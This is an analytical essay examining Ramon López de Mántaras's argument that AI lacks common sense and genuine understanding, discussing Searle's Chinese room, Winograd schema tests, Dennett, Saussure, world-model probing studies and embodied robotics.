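# Ramon López de Mántaras's argument that AI lacks common sense and genuine understanding

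## What does López de Mántaras claim, and what do weak, strong, specialised and general AI mean?

Ramon López de Mántaras, born in 1952, is a Spanish computer scientist who argues that artificial intelligence, however skilled, lacks common sense and does not understand anything it processes. He has worked in the field since 1975, according to CiTIUS, a research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela whose external scientific committee he chairs. He founded and directed the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the CSIC, Spain's national research council. He became known for his work on learning from experience and on case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. He now studies reasoning by analogy, the learning of cause and effect, and transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learnt on one task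 to another.

Those last interests closely match what he thinks AI is missing, and he criticises the field as an insider. He ranks building a machine with general intelligence alongside explaining the origin of life as a scientific goal, and his essays usually go on to propose ways to build one. He has made the case to general readers in magazine articles and lectures in Spanish, Catalan and English, and has also written a popular book, *100 cosas que hay que saber sobre inteligencia artificial* (2024).

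### The argument in steps

López de Mántaras (2018), in *Towards Artificial Intelligence*, gave the argument in compact form. A longer version of the same essay is BBVA OpenMind's *The Future of AI*. Put in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Every AI system so far is specialised. It does one kind of task and cannot carry its skill to another.
2. General AI, which could do a wide range of very different tasks, needs common-sense knowledge: the obvious facts about objects, people, causes and effects that nearly everyone knows and seldom states, such as that water flows downward.
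3. That knowledge comes from living in the world, by acting on one's surroundings and sensing what happens.
4. Machines have not lived in the world in this way, and they lack the knowledge.
5. Without it they cannot deeply understand language or interpret what their sensors pick up. They have what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "competence without comprehension", meaning that they do things well without understanding them.

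López de Mántaras often does not separate the claims that AI is specialised, that it lacks common sense, and that it does not understand. These claims need different evidence. Anyone can check the first by giving a system a second kind of task. Researchers can test the second, at least roughly, with questions whose answers everybody knows. The third is harder to test, because a critic could still deny that a machine understood those questions even if it answered them all correctly.

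There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4. Even if people get their common sense from living in the world, it might also come from something else, as López de Mántaras's own proposals suggest. In both essays he asks for better knowledge-representation languages, which are formal notations for recording facts about objects, situations and causes so that a program can reason with them. A machine that used these recorded facts would get its common sense second-hand, from the people who wrote them down. If that can work, anyone who denies that a machine could also get common sense by learning from the enormous amount of text people have written needs a further argument. López de Mántaras does argue that symbols mean nothing to a machine without a body, but that argument is about understanding. It leaves open how many common-sense facts such a machine could acquire and use.

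### Breadth and minds

López de Mántaras relies on two distinctions, one of which is about the breadth of a system's behaviour. A specialised system (*específica* in his Spanish) does one kind of task, like a chess program that cannot play draughts, while a general system can do many very different kinds, as people can.

The other distinction, between "weak" and "strong" AI, is about whether a program is a mind. López de Mántaras takes it from the American philosopher John Searle, who introduced it in 1980. If strong AI existed, a properly programmed computer would be a mind, not just a simulation of one. López de Mántaras says that strong AI must be general, but that general AI need not be strong, because a machine could show the full range of human abilities without having any mental states.

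| | Not a mind | A mind (strong AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | All AI up to 2018, on his account | Excluded by his rule |
| General | Possible in principle | The aim of AI's founders, as he reads them; Searle argued that running a program could never be enough for it |

López de Mántaras uses "weak AI" too narrowly for the term to serve as the heading of the left-hand column. In both essays he writes that weak AI, according to Searle, consists of programs that carry out specific tasks.

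Searle defined the terms differently in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He described weak AI as the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers formulate and test hypotheses more rigorously. Strong AI was the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. Neither definition refers to how many tasks a program can do. Searle's main example of a strong-AI claim concerned a very narrow program, written by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories, such as one about a man ordering a hamburger in a restaurant. Searle attacked the claim that such a program understood the story.

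So the link between weak AI and narrow tasks is López de Mántaras's own. A few lines later he also gives Searle's sense, associating weak AI with building programs to test hypotheses about deduction or learning. The two senses differ on the bottom left cell of the table, a general machine without a mind. If "weak" means narrow, such a machine is neither weak nor strong, so there is no name for what his rule allows. His verdict that all existing AI is "weak and specific" would also make the same claim twice. On Searle's definition it makes two claims, and a very broad system would refute "specific" but not "weak".

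The rule is also open to question. López de Mántaras reasons that a computer with a mind should be able to think as a human does, and would therefore be general. This follows if the mind is a human one, but many animals plausibly have minds without anything like the range of human thought, and it isn't clear why a program couldn't have such a mind. Little in his argument depends on this, since he thinks no current system has a mind of any sort.

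### The physical symbol system hypothesis

López de Mántaras sees the search for general AI as the test of a hypothesis that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's American founders, put forward in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. According to the hypothesis, what they called physical symbol systems provide means that are both necessary and sufficient for behaving with general intelligence.

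In the BBVA OpenMind essay, he describes symbols as entities that combine into larger structures, much as atoms combine into molecules. Processes create new symbols, change the relations among them, store them, and detect whether two are the same or different. The system is physical because its symbols have a material basis, which is electronic circuits in a computer and networks of neurons in a person. According to the hypothesis, the material does not matter as long as it allows symbols to be processed.

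Newell and Simon's hypothesis contains two claims. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. A generally intelligent creature that did not work by processing symbols would refute this claim. "Sufficient" means that people can organise any large enough physical symbol system so that it behaves with general intelligence. This second claim is the one that matters for AI, because a digital computer is a physical symbol system. If the claim is true, the right program would make a computer generally intelligent.

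López de Mántaras thinks nobody should accept or reject this hypothesis before doing the experiments, and he even defines AI as the science that does them. Newell and Simon also treated the question as empirical, and called their lecture "Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry". His definition helps explain why spectacular results in one domain don't sway him. The hypothesis is about *general* intelligent action, and a program that plays superhuman chess is hardly evidence for it. Decades of failure are also weak evidence against it, because the claim is that some program would succeed, and there are always more programs to try.

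Newell and Simon's hypothesis is also a claim about action, so an experiment of this kind could show that a machine belongs in the bottom row of the table, but not which column it belongs in. López de Mántaras writes that Newell and Simon had strong AI in mind. Searle read them the same way, citing earlier work in which they claimed that computers have the same kind of cognition as humans. Even so, a computer that passed every behavioural test would confirm the sufficiency half of their hypothesis but would not answer Searle's question.

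He is not entirely neutral, because later in the same essay he writes that "without a body general intelligence cannot exist". If that is true, no program can make an ordinary computer generally intelligent, and the sufficiency half is false as stated. Perhaps he means it as a prediction of the experiment's result. In his 2024 lecture he instead asked whether an AI could learn a model of the world without a body.

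### What he has kept and what he has added

López de Mántaras's position on common sense has barely changed. In *Breves consideraciones sobre la inteligencia artificial*, written after DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, he argued that deep understanding of language and visual scenes is possible only with common-sense knowledge. In 2018 he called common sense the fundamental requirement for AI with the generality and depth of human intelligence. In *Intel·ligència artificial* (2022), he wrote that the field had been stuck on the problem for more than fifty years, with no sign of a solution in the short or medium term. In the slides for his 2024 lecture, *¿Es realmente inteligente la Inteligencia Artificial?*, he again named it as the main obstacle to general AI.

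López de Mántaras's claims about machine understanding have become harsher. In his 2018 essay, he denied that machines can understand language *deeply*. By 2022 he was writing that image-recognition systems understand "absolutely nothing" about the things they identify, and in 2024 he used the same phrase about ChatGPT's understanding of the text it generates. Evidence of patchy or shallow understanding would contradict the later claims but not the earlier one.

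López de Mántaras has kept much the same explanation for the lack of progress, though the systems he criticises have changed. *El traje nuevo de la inteligencia artificial* (López de Mántaras, 2020) argued that general AI was far off because the field relied on deep learning, and that more computing power or a few refinements would not fix this. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and he discussed it mainly through image recognition and board games. Two years later he expected more generalist systems in the medium term, able to do several tasks excellently. He thought they would very possibly combine learning from data with reasoning based on mathematical logic. Much broader systems arrived soon afterwards, but they were language models, which are neural networks trained mainly to predict text, rather than the combination he had favoured.

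He responded to them in his 2024 lecture. He still equated current AI with specialised AI, giving examples that ranged from AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to virtual assistants. The new question was whether language models reason or only recite a paraphrase of something close to their training data. To answer it, he used a counterfactual task, which is a familiar task with one rule changed so that a memorised answer no longer works. OpenAI's GPT-4 was right 90% of the time when asked whether a series of opening moves in chess was legal. When the knights and bishops swapped starting positions, its accuracy fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

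López de Mántaras concluded that such models neither reason nor understand, and that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, is not the road to general AI but "quite the opposite". The chess result is good evidence that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar kinds of openings, but it covers only one task and one model from 2023, while his conclusion is about language models in general. In *¿És realment intel·ligent la Intel·ligència Artificial?*, an undated abstract for a talk, he also complained that the people who build these systems have concentrated on rhetoric instead of language understanding.

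In 2026 he talked more about cost and control. He gave an interview that June, when an association of Galician computer engineers honoured him. Forgenex's *Generative AI is an energy and cognitive dead end* (2026) adapts that interview and credits it to ComputerWorld, so the quotations are second-hand. He recalls that people in the 1960s promised human-level AI within 15 or 20 years, and says that it still does not exist in 2026. He calls the AI of more than four years ago "more cognitively interesting" and objects to the energy that generative AI consumes. His alternative is neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning and is essentially the hybrid he was recommending in 2022.

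His most awkward statement for step 1 came on 18 September 2026, at a briefing reported in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026). OpenAI had just launched its GPT-6 Astra model and announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, while mathematicians accused it of plagiarism. López de Mántaras attributed much of the alarm about AI to marketing, because describing models in human terms makes them look more powerful to investors and the public. He also distinguished general-purpose tools, such as ChatGPT and Claude, from tools like AlphaFold that make specific advances possible, and he wanted to redirect AI towards systems that are "far more specific", more transparent and more controllable. The Spanish version, SMC España's *Inteligencia artificial, sus ‘superpoderes’ y el relato apocalíptico* (2026), has "mucho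 más específicos", which uses the same adjective as his term for specialised AI.

The phrase "general-purpose" is SMC Spain's paraphrase, and López de Mántaras may have meant only that these products have many uses, which falls well short of general intelligence. But in 2022 he had defined specialised AI as AI that can do only a single task, and ChatGPT doesn't fit that definition. His call for more specific systems, which is in his own words, would also make little sense if every system were already specialised. Specialisation used to be his main complaint about AI, but by 2026 he was recommending it.

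## What is common-sense knowledge, and have machines passed the tests for it?

In the slides for his 2024 lecture, López de Mántaras described common-sense knowledge as obvious, practical, shared by everybody and drawn from experience of life. He wrote that it leads people to reasonable conclusions that fit the situation and have an explanation, and that it is quick to use but still takes reasoning. He contrasted it with expert knowledge, such as the fact that nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into a heavier one.

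Besides the downward flow of water, he has given these examples, and he thinks there are many millions more:

- Parents are years older than their children.
- People who die stay dead.
- To move an object on a string, one pulls the string and does not push it.
- A glass fits in a cupboard, but a cupboard does not fit in a glass.
- Nobody can walk through a wall or be in two places at once.

Some common-sense knowledge is about other people's minds. Small children soon learn that certain things make their parents angry, and López de Mántaras took this to mean that children have a mental model of other people and can reason with it.

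López de Mántaras says that common sense is quick but isn't "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, automatic thinking. However, in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a history of one test for common sense, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) describe very similar inferences as a System 1 process, which readers carry out before they notice there was anything to work out. If he is right that reasoning is essential to common sense, a machine that answered a test question correctly by recalling similar sentences would not be using common sense.

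The other feature is that common sense comes from experience of life. This could describe where people get it or be part of the definition. If it is part of the definition, a machine that has not lived cannot have common sense however well it answers, so no test is needed. López de Mántaras has not always tied the knowledge itself to lived experience. In a talk from around 2011, which Vice quotes, he pointed out that encyclopedias don't generally mention that water flows downhill, but nearly ten thousand websites did. He said this was why people considered the internet the best available store of common-sense knowledge. Developers have since trained language models on a large part of that store.

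### Juan and the cash machine

The facts in the list look trivial individually. In a 2020 essay, López de Mántaras used a short story to show how many of them a reader must already know to understand an ordinary text. In the story, Juan has no cash. It is Friday, and after dinner he goes to the only cash machine in his village, which is out of order and keeps his card. On the way home he meets a friend and they go to the bar for a beer. They have more than one, and Juan is rather merry when he gets home.

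López de Mántaras lists about a dozen things that any reader would gather from this. Some are conclusions about Juan, and others are general facts that lead to those conclusions. He states several of the facts in the right-hand column below and leaves the rest to the reader.

| What the reader concludes | What the reader has to know already |
|---|---|
| The card is a bank card | Cash machines give out money to people with bank cards |
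| Juan got no cash | A broken machine that keeps the card doesn't pay out |
| The village is very small | Larger places have several cash machines |
| The friend paid, or the bar let Juan pay later | Bars charge for drinks, and owners in a small village know their customers |
| Juan drank a little too much | Beer contains alcohol, which can make people euphoric |
| He got home late | Dinner, a walk and several beers take up an evening |
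| He could not get the card back before Monday | Banks close at the weekend |

"It was Friday" seems irrelevant until the last row. There are two plausible answers to who paid, and the reader can't settle the question knowing only that the beer cost money and Juan had none. If Juan then found a banknote in his coat, the reader would drop both answers. Most common-sense conclusions are provisional in this way, but in classical logic adding a premise never cancels a conclusion. Researchers who wanted to write common sense down as rules therefore had to develop other kinds of logic.

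López de Mántaras wrote that no existing language-processing system could make these inferences. He was thinking of programs like Google Translate, which could translate a text well without deeply analyzing its meaning. He did not report trying the story on a system. His claim no longer holds, since today's chatbots routinely answer questions like "Who paid for the beer?" But the Juan story would now be a poor test, because the essay includes the answers and a model may have trained on both the story and the answers. A new story with different details would be fairer.

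### The needle and the apple

Understanding a single sentence can require the same sort of knowledge. In López de Mántaras's 2024 slides, somebody reports pricking an apple with a needle and adds that, on pulling it out, it had a hole. Grammar doesn't settle which one has the hole. Both nouns are feminine in Spanish, and a reader who assumed that the second "it" meant the same thing as the first would put the hole in the needle. People choose the apple because they know that sharp objects make holes in soft ones.

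The example very probably comes from Davis and Marcus's *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which uses a pin and a carrot. The same paragraph of the article contains another of López de Mántaras's examples, in which one person holds a much smaller one and nobody needs to ask which is the father and which is the son. The pin and carrot suit the purpose slightly better because a sewing needle does have a hole, its eye.

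Davis and Marcus also showed how a program can get such sentences right without knowing anything about the situation. In 2015 Google Translate chose the correct German verbs for a working electrician, meaning one who is labouring, and a working telephone, meaning one that functions. It could do this because "electrician" often appears near the German word for labouring. When Davis and Marcus put a few more words between the noun and the verb, it swapped the verbs, producing a functioning electrician and a labouring telephone. A good test of common sense has to prevent a program from succeeding by word association alone.

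### From the Turing test to Winograd schemas

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which. In his 2024 book, López de Mántaras calls the test a poor indicator of intelligence because it tests the ability to deceive more than intelligence, and covers only the mental processes that people can put into words. It leaves out perception, movement and finding one's way around a room, which matter a great deal for robots. He would prefer a set of tests covering all the abilities that make up intelligence, above all the ability to acquire common sense.

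López de Mántaras also wrote that no program had passed the Turing test, but one since has. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test with five-minute conversations, and interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The model did this well only when told to play a particular character, which gives some support to López de Mántaras's complaint about deception.

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had already proposed a replacement for the Turing test in 2011. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern published a fuller version a year later in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. They too objected to the deception in Turing's test, because a machine would have to invent a false identity to answer a question about its height. They also thought conversation makes it too easy to dodge questions. Programs that won the Loebner competition, a restricted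 version of Turing's test, relied largely on jokes and canned small talk to get through their five minutes. Unlike López de Mántaras, they accepted that typed English was enough to display intelligence.

Their test consists of Winograd schemas, named after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, but the difference changes what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In Winograd's example, the city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence. "They" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. A reader works this out by knowing why a council might refuse a permit.

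Levesque's standard example is about a trophy that doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because it's too big. The question is what "it" refers to, and the answer is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase.

The swap blocks many shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will choose the suitcase both times, which is right for "small" and wrong for "big". Since the examiners pick one sentence from each pair at random, the program can expect to score 50%, the same as guessing. The same is true of any trick that relies only on the words the two sentences share.

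The swapped word itself might still give the answer away. Levesque and colleagues therefore ruled out pairs like the one in which women stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", because only women can be pregnant and only pills carcinogenic. They also rejected a sentence in which a racing car passed a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" go together, and replaced the car with a delivery truck. In the councilmen example, they thought it "wildly implausible" that statistics about words could lead a program to switch its answer correctly when the word changed.

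The needle sentence is only half of a schema. To complete it, someone would need to find a small change that made the needle the obvious answer without giving the answer away. Such changes are hard to find. Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, produced about three schemas an hour, and the standard set contains only 285 sentences.

### From guessing to 90%

People get about 95% of the schemas right, but for several years machines did little better than chance. The only contest took place in 2016 at IJCAI, a major AI conference, with six entries and sixty qualifying questions, most from existing books. IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* gives one from a Babar story, in which a rich old man gives the elephant his wallet and the reader has to work out what five pronouns refer to. The best entry scored 58%, which is weak evidence of any ability, because if each question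 had two possible answers, the best of six programs that guessed would do as well about half the time.

Scores soon rose sharply. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original sentences reached 57.1% in 2018. Kocijan and colleagues record 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. The successful systems were language models fine-tuned (trained further) on pronoun problems like those in the test.

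The people who declared the test defeated included Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped create it, and Kocijan, who had built the system that scored 72.5%. But they concluded that solving Winograd schemas does not show common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this by email in February 2011, predicting that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow problem without advancing language understanding.

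Kocijan and colleagues give several reasons, which are not equally strong:

Some of the test sentences could be solved by word association. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program could choose the roof simply because people repair roofs far more often than trees. Trichelair and colleagues found 37 such sentences among 273. That is too few to explain the scores, because a program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would get about 57%.

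Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that scores dropped significantly when they corrected for lax scoring, remaining clues in the questions, and knowledge leaked from the training data. This is a more serious problem, and it has grown because the schemas have been online for more than a decade and a newer model may have seen them.

A model fine-tuned on pronouns might use the fact that small things fit in large ones to resolve a pronoun, and fail to use it for any other task. This was a good objection to the systems of 2019, but it is much weaker against a chatbot that uses the same model to resolve the pronoun, explain the answer and advise somebody on packing a suitcase. Kocijan and colleagues themselves note that Elazar's analysis did not cover models that had learned without task-specific training.

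The schemas cover only a narrow range of common sense. They touch on space, physical objects and social life, but only one deals with what people think about other people's beliefs. Davis and Marcus illustrate what is missing with the scene in *The Godfather* where a film producer wakes up next to the severed head of his horse. To follow it, a viewer has to see that whoever left the head there expects the producer to realise he could be next.

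The test's designers assumed that because people need common sense to resolve these pronouns, a machine would need it too. Kocijan and colleagues admit that they made this mistake. A machine may do the same task by another method. This objection removes a reason for thinking that the models had common sense, but it is not evidence that they lacked it.

### If no test is reliable

López de Mántaras has also pointed to research funding as a sign of how hard the problem is. In 2022 he wrote that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had announced in late 2018 that it would put two billion dollars into a programme to give machines common sense. DARPA did start a programme called Machine Common Sense around then, but the two billion appears to be the figure for AI Next, a campaign DARPA announced in September 2018 to fund many kinds of new and existing AI programmes, of which common sense was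 only one part.

His reply to high test scores is better. In his 2024 book, López de Mántaras cites a survey of common-sense tests that Davis published in October 2023. As he reports it, the tests have serious flaws and leave many aspects of common sense unexamined, so there is no reliable way to measure how much of it AI systems have. (He puts the number of tests at twelve, which must be a slip or a small selection, as Davis's own collection already held 157 in January 2023.)

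This is a fair reason to distrust a score of 90%, but it also counts against his own confidence. In the same year, he told teachers and researchers to use generative AI with common sense because the AI has none. If nobody can measure a system's common sense, it is hard to see how he knows that it has none.

López de Mántaras can consistently dismiss the high scores and still take the errors seriously, because one clear mistake about strings or cupboards reveals a gap, while no number of correct answers on a flawed test can prove that there are no gaps. But such errors show only that a system's common sense is incomplete or unreliable. To show that it is absent, he would need either a reliable test that the systems fail, which he says does not exist, or a definition that requires common sense to come from lived experience. That definition would settle the argument in his favor, but his conclusion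 would no longer help anyone predict what a machine will get wrong.

Kocijan and colleagues doubted that any large set of short questions could adequately test common sense. They suggested broader tasks that are harder to mark, such as reading a long document and answering open questions about it, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. When they wrote this, in January 2023, there were almost no common-sense tests with free-form answers. People now routinely use language models for both tasks. Everyday use is not a controlled test, and it does not show how often the models get obvious things wrong. Still, a system with no common-sense knowledge at all could hardly follow instructions from people who leave most of what they mean unsaid, as the Juan story does.

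## Why does he say that skilled machines understand nothing?

López de Mántaras could accept that chatbots follow instructions written for people and still deny that they understand them. He gives five reasons, each from an earlier thinker: the philosophers John Searle, Daniel Dennett and Hubert Dreyfus, the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. These thinkers disagreed about what a machine would need to understand, and some of their disagreements carry over into his argument.

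### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and choosing which ones to pass back out. Unknown to him, one batch gives background information about a subject such as restaurants, another tells a story, and a third asks questions about it. The symbols he passes out are answers to those questions, and the rules are the program. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

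In 2020 López de Mántaras wrote that time has proved Searle right, because the room does not understand Chinese, just as Google Translate does not understand the texts it translates. But the history of AI can't settle this, because Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect. How well a machine translates is therefore not evidence for or against Searle's argument.

Researchers at Berkeley gave Searle what he called the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands the story. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

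This answer relies on the inference that if the man doesn't understand, nothing inside him does. Such inferences can fail. A person's visual system works out distances from small differences between the images in the two eyes, yet most people could not do that geometry or even report that it was happening. Searle considered that the man might contain a separate subsystem for Chinese. He replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

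The dispute is over whether the whole system in Searle's Chinese room understands. Searle fairly accused his critics of insisting without argument that it does. But his own evidence that it doesn't is what the man in the room would notice, and his critics never said that the man understood. The thought experiment shows that good answers don't guarantee understanding. López de Mántaras needs a stronger conclusion, because he holds that machines that give good answers understand nothing.

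### Dennett's phrase

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the wider target of the Chinese room is functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, regardless of what it is made of. Dennett was a functionalist and one of the Chinese room's best-known critics, which makes him a surprising ally for anyone who thinks Searle was right.

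Dennett explained "competence without comprehension" at length in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). One of his examples is a termite mound that looks remarkably like Gaudí's Sagrada Família. Unlike Gaudí, none of the termites that built it had a plan. Likewise, Alan Turing showed that a machine could do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett wanted to explain how comprehension could arise in a world that began without any. He argued that it consists of competences accumulated through evolution and culture, and that it comes in degrees.

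Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a story that leads readers to a conclusion by keeping their attention off the complicated parts, in this case the rulebook. The rulebook would have to capture an enormous amount about restaurants, people and conversation to answer any question as a native speaker would, and a man working through it by hand might need lifetimes to produce one reply. Readers tend to picture somebody shuffling a few cards, who obviously understands nothing.

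López de Mántaras can cite both Searle and Dennett against a particular system, since neither thought that the AI of his time understood what it was doing. But they disagree about more capable systems. Searle said that he understood German in part, while a computer's understanding was zero, and on his view extra skill would not change that. On Dennett's account, enough of the right skills would amount to understanding.

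The example that López de Mántaras gave in 2022 fits Dennett's view much better. He said that an image-recognition system can identify a person in front of a wall without knowing that people can't walk through walls. That system lacks a competence that present-day chatbots have. If he means the phrase in Dennett's sense, he should say that a chatbot understands somewhat more than the image-recognition system did. The claim that machines understand "absolutely nothing" is Searle's, and he would need Searle's argument to support it.

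### Words without meanings

In a 2023 interview with the terminology journal Terminàlia, López de Mántaras based an argument about language models on Saussure's division of the linguistic sign into the signifier, a word's form, and the signified, its meaning. He said that language models train only on signifiers, so there is "no possibility" that they will learn meanings. He largely agreed with the computational linguist Emily Bender, who calls such models "stochastic parrots" because they join word forms according to probabilities, without reference to meaning.

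Bender had made the case with Alexander Koller in 2020, in a story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them, but it has never seen anything they talk about. Bender and Koller thought it would be unable to help if the other person asked how to fend off a bear with some sticks. Chatbots now handle requests like this easily, so the story is no longer a guide to what a system trained on text will fail to do. Bender could still argue that the reply has meaning only in the mind of the person reading it.

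López de Mántaras conceded in the interview that language models do understand if understanding only means producing text that people find coherent. He considers this definition superficial, and it is, but a system could do more than this without matching full human understanding. For example, it could draw new conclusions from a text, notice when the text contradicts itself, or use it to carry out a task. A teacher would check for these abilities before deciding that a pupil had understood a chapter.

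Saussure's theory supports the argument less than it seems to. His signified is a concept, not a thing in the world, and he held that a word's value depends on how it differs from other words in the language. French *mouton* has a different value from English *sheep* because English also has *mutton* for the meat. A language model has plenty of evidence about such relations among words.

The complaint is about the link between words and things. Barcelona City Council's *Myths and realities of artificial intelligence* (2023), in which López de Mántaras repeats much of his 2022 essay, argues more clearly that models lack the "real-world reference points" that would give words their content. This is the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a system come to mean things in the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named it in 1990, compared it to learning Chinese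 as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols.

In the Terminàlia interview, López de Mántaras also said that large language models train on images and speech as well as text, which complicates his argument. A model that has learnt to match the word "apple" with photographs of apples has learnt from more than word forms. He could reply that a photograph is only another set of numbers to a machine, but that would be a different argument, and it would make his views about robots harder to defend.

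### Looking for a model of the world

Researchers can also check what a network has learnt by examining its internal activity. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the kind used in language models on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flipping their opponent's discs. The training data contained only the names of the moves, without the rules or any description of the board.

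After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network proposed an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. It did almost as well when Li and colleagues removed from its training data every game that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, so it could not simply have been repeating memorized games. They then trained a second network, called a probe, to predict from the first network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% when they attached it to an untrained network.

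A probe might pick up information that the network never uses. To test for this, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal activity so that it represented one disc as flipped. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. So the network had built a model of the board from sequences of symbols and used it to predict moves.

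Othello is an easy case, because the moves completely determine the board. Text about Barcelona does not determine Barcelona. Work from 2025 supports both sides:

- Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard repeated the Othello study with seven language models and found that all of them learnt the layout of the board.
- Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces between the bodies, the results implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. Their Othello networks often reconstructed the board wrongly in ways that left the list of legal moves correct, which suggests that the networks had kept only what they needed for prediction.
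- Researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the internal activity was the same in all three languages. When they replaced the activity for "small" with the activity for "hot", the model gave an opposite of "hot" in whichever language the question used.

Something that stays the same when the English, French and Chinese words change is a good candidate for Saussure's signified. These results count strongly against the claim of "no possibility". They don't show that the concepts are complete or reliable, and the orbit experiment shows that a network can predict very well from a poor model of what it is predicting.

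### Would a body help?

López de Mántaras also thinks that deep understanding requires a model of the world, though by 2024 he left open whether an AI needs a body to learn one. He was firmer in 2018, when he held that abstract representations have no semantic content without a body. A robot, by contrast, can connect signals from its sensors with symbols it generated from what it sensed before.

López de Mántaras credits Dreyfus as one of the first to argue that intelligence needs a body. Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy in 1965, and later drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue that human intelligence depends on our needs, desires and pleasures and on how our bodies move. He also thought that skilled people mostly respond directly to a situation, without consulting an inner description of it. López de Mántaras adopts Dreyfus's claim about the body but leaves out much of the reasoning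 behind it, since he wants robots that ground their symbolic descriptions, and better languages for writing those descriptions.

His institute tried the idea on iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child. Ribes (2015) describes the set-up in *Incremental Active Learning of Sensorimotor Models in Developmental Robotics*, a doctoral thesis that López de Mántaras co-supervised. The robot used its finger to drag a yellow disc around a virtual keyboard displayed on a touch-sensitive table. The disc's position determined the note and its tempo, and the robot had to discover which positions produced which sounds.

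To decide where to explore, the robot considered several possible positions, estimated how much each would reduce its uncertainty, and favoured the ones that would reduce it most. Ribes evaluated what the robot had learnt after 20, 80 and 200 samples. The robot also learnt a model of its own reaching movements and used the model to correct them. Finally, a person played a sequence on four of the virtual keys and the robot imitated it.

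López de Mántaras describes this as learning causes (finger positions) and effects (notes), which seems right. But the experiment supports the value of acting more than the value of having a body. A program that could send coordinates directly to the keyboard software and receive the notes back could learn the same connections, missing only how to reach for the keys.

Another of his examples is PLATO, a DeepMind system that learns basic facts about objects, such as that they continue to exist, by watching videos rather than by acting. In *Physical AI and Common Sense*, a report on one of his talks, the Bankinter Innovation Foundation presents PLATO as support for physical AI, although PLATO has no body and cannot touch anything.

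Searle's view creates a deeper problem. Some of his critics, whom he associated with Yale, gave what is called the robot reply. They argued that if the computer were put inside a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols would acquire meaning from its dealings with the world. Searle rejected this too. He imagined himself in a room inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera and some of those he passes out move the robot's legs. He doesn't know this and is still only following rules about shapes, so the body has not helped him understand anything.

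López de Mántaras cannot accept both Searle's argument and the hope that a body would supply meaning. In a 2020 essay, he wrote that Searle was right and that an image is, to the machine, just an enormous matrix of numbers. A robot's camera produces the same kind of matrix, so if numbers can't become meaningful inside a computer, moving the computer into a robot only gives it more of them. If they can become meaningful through a robot's dealings with the world, then Searle was wrong about programs in robots, and it is harder to be sure that programs understand nothing when they learn from pictures, videos or the results of their own commands.

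He seems to have sided with Searle since then. *La inteligencia artificial y el «problema difícil» de la conciencia*, published in Telos, is very probably by López de Mántaras, as it repeats his descriptions of Newell and Simon's hypothesis almost word for word, though it now calls the hypothesis false. It argues that real understanding requires consciousness and that consciousness is rooted in biology, so even an AI with a body can't understand the world or language, since it isn't alive.

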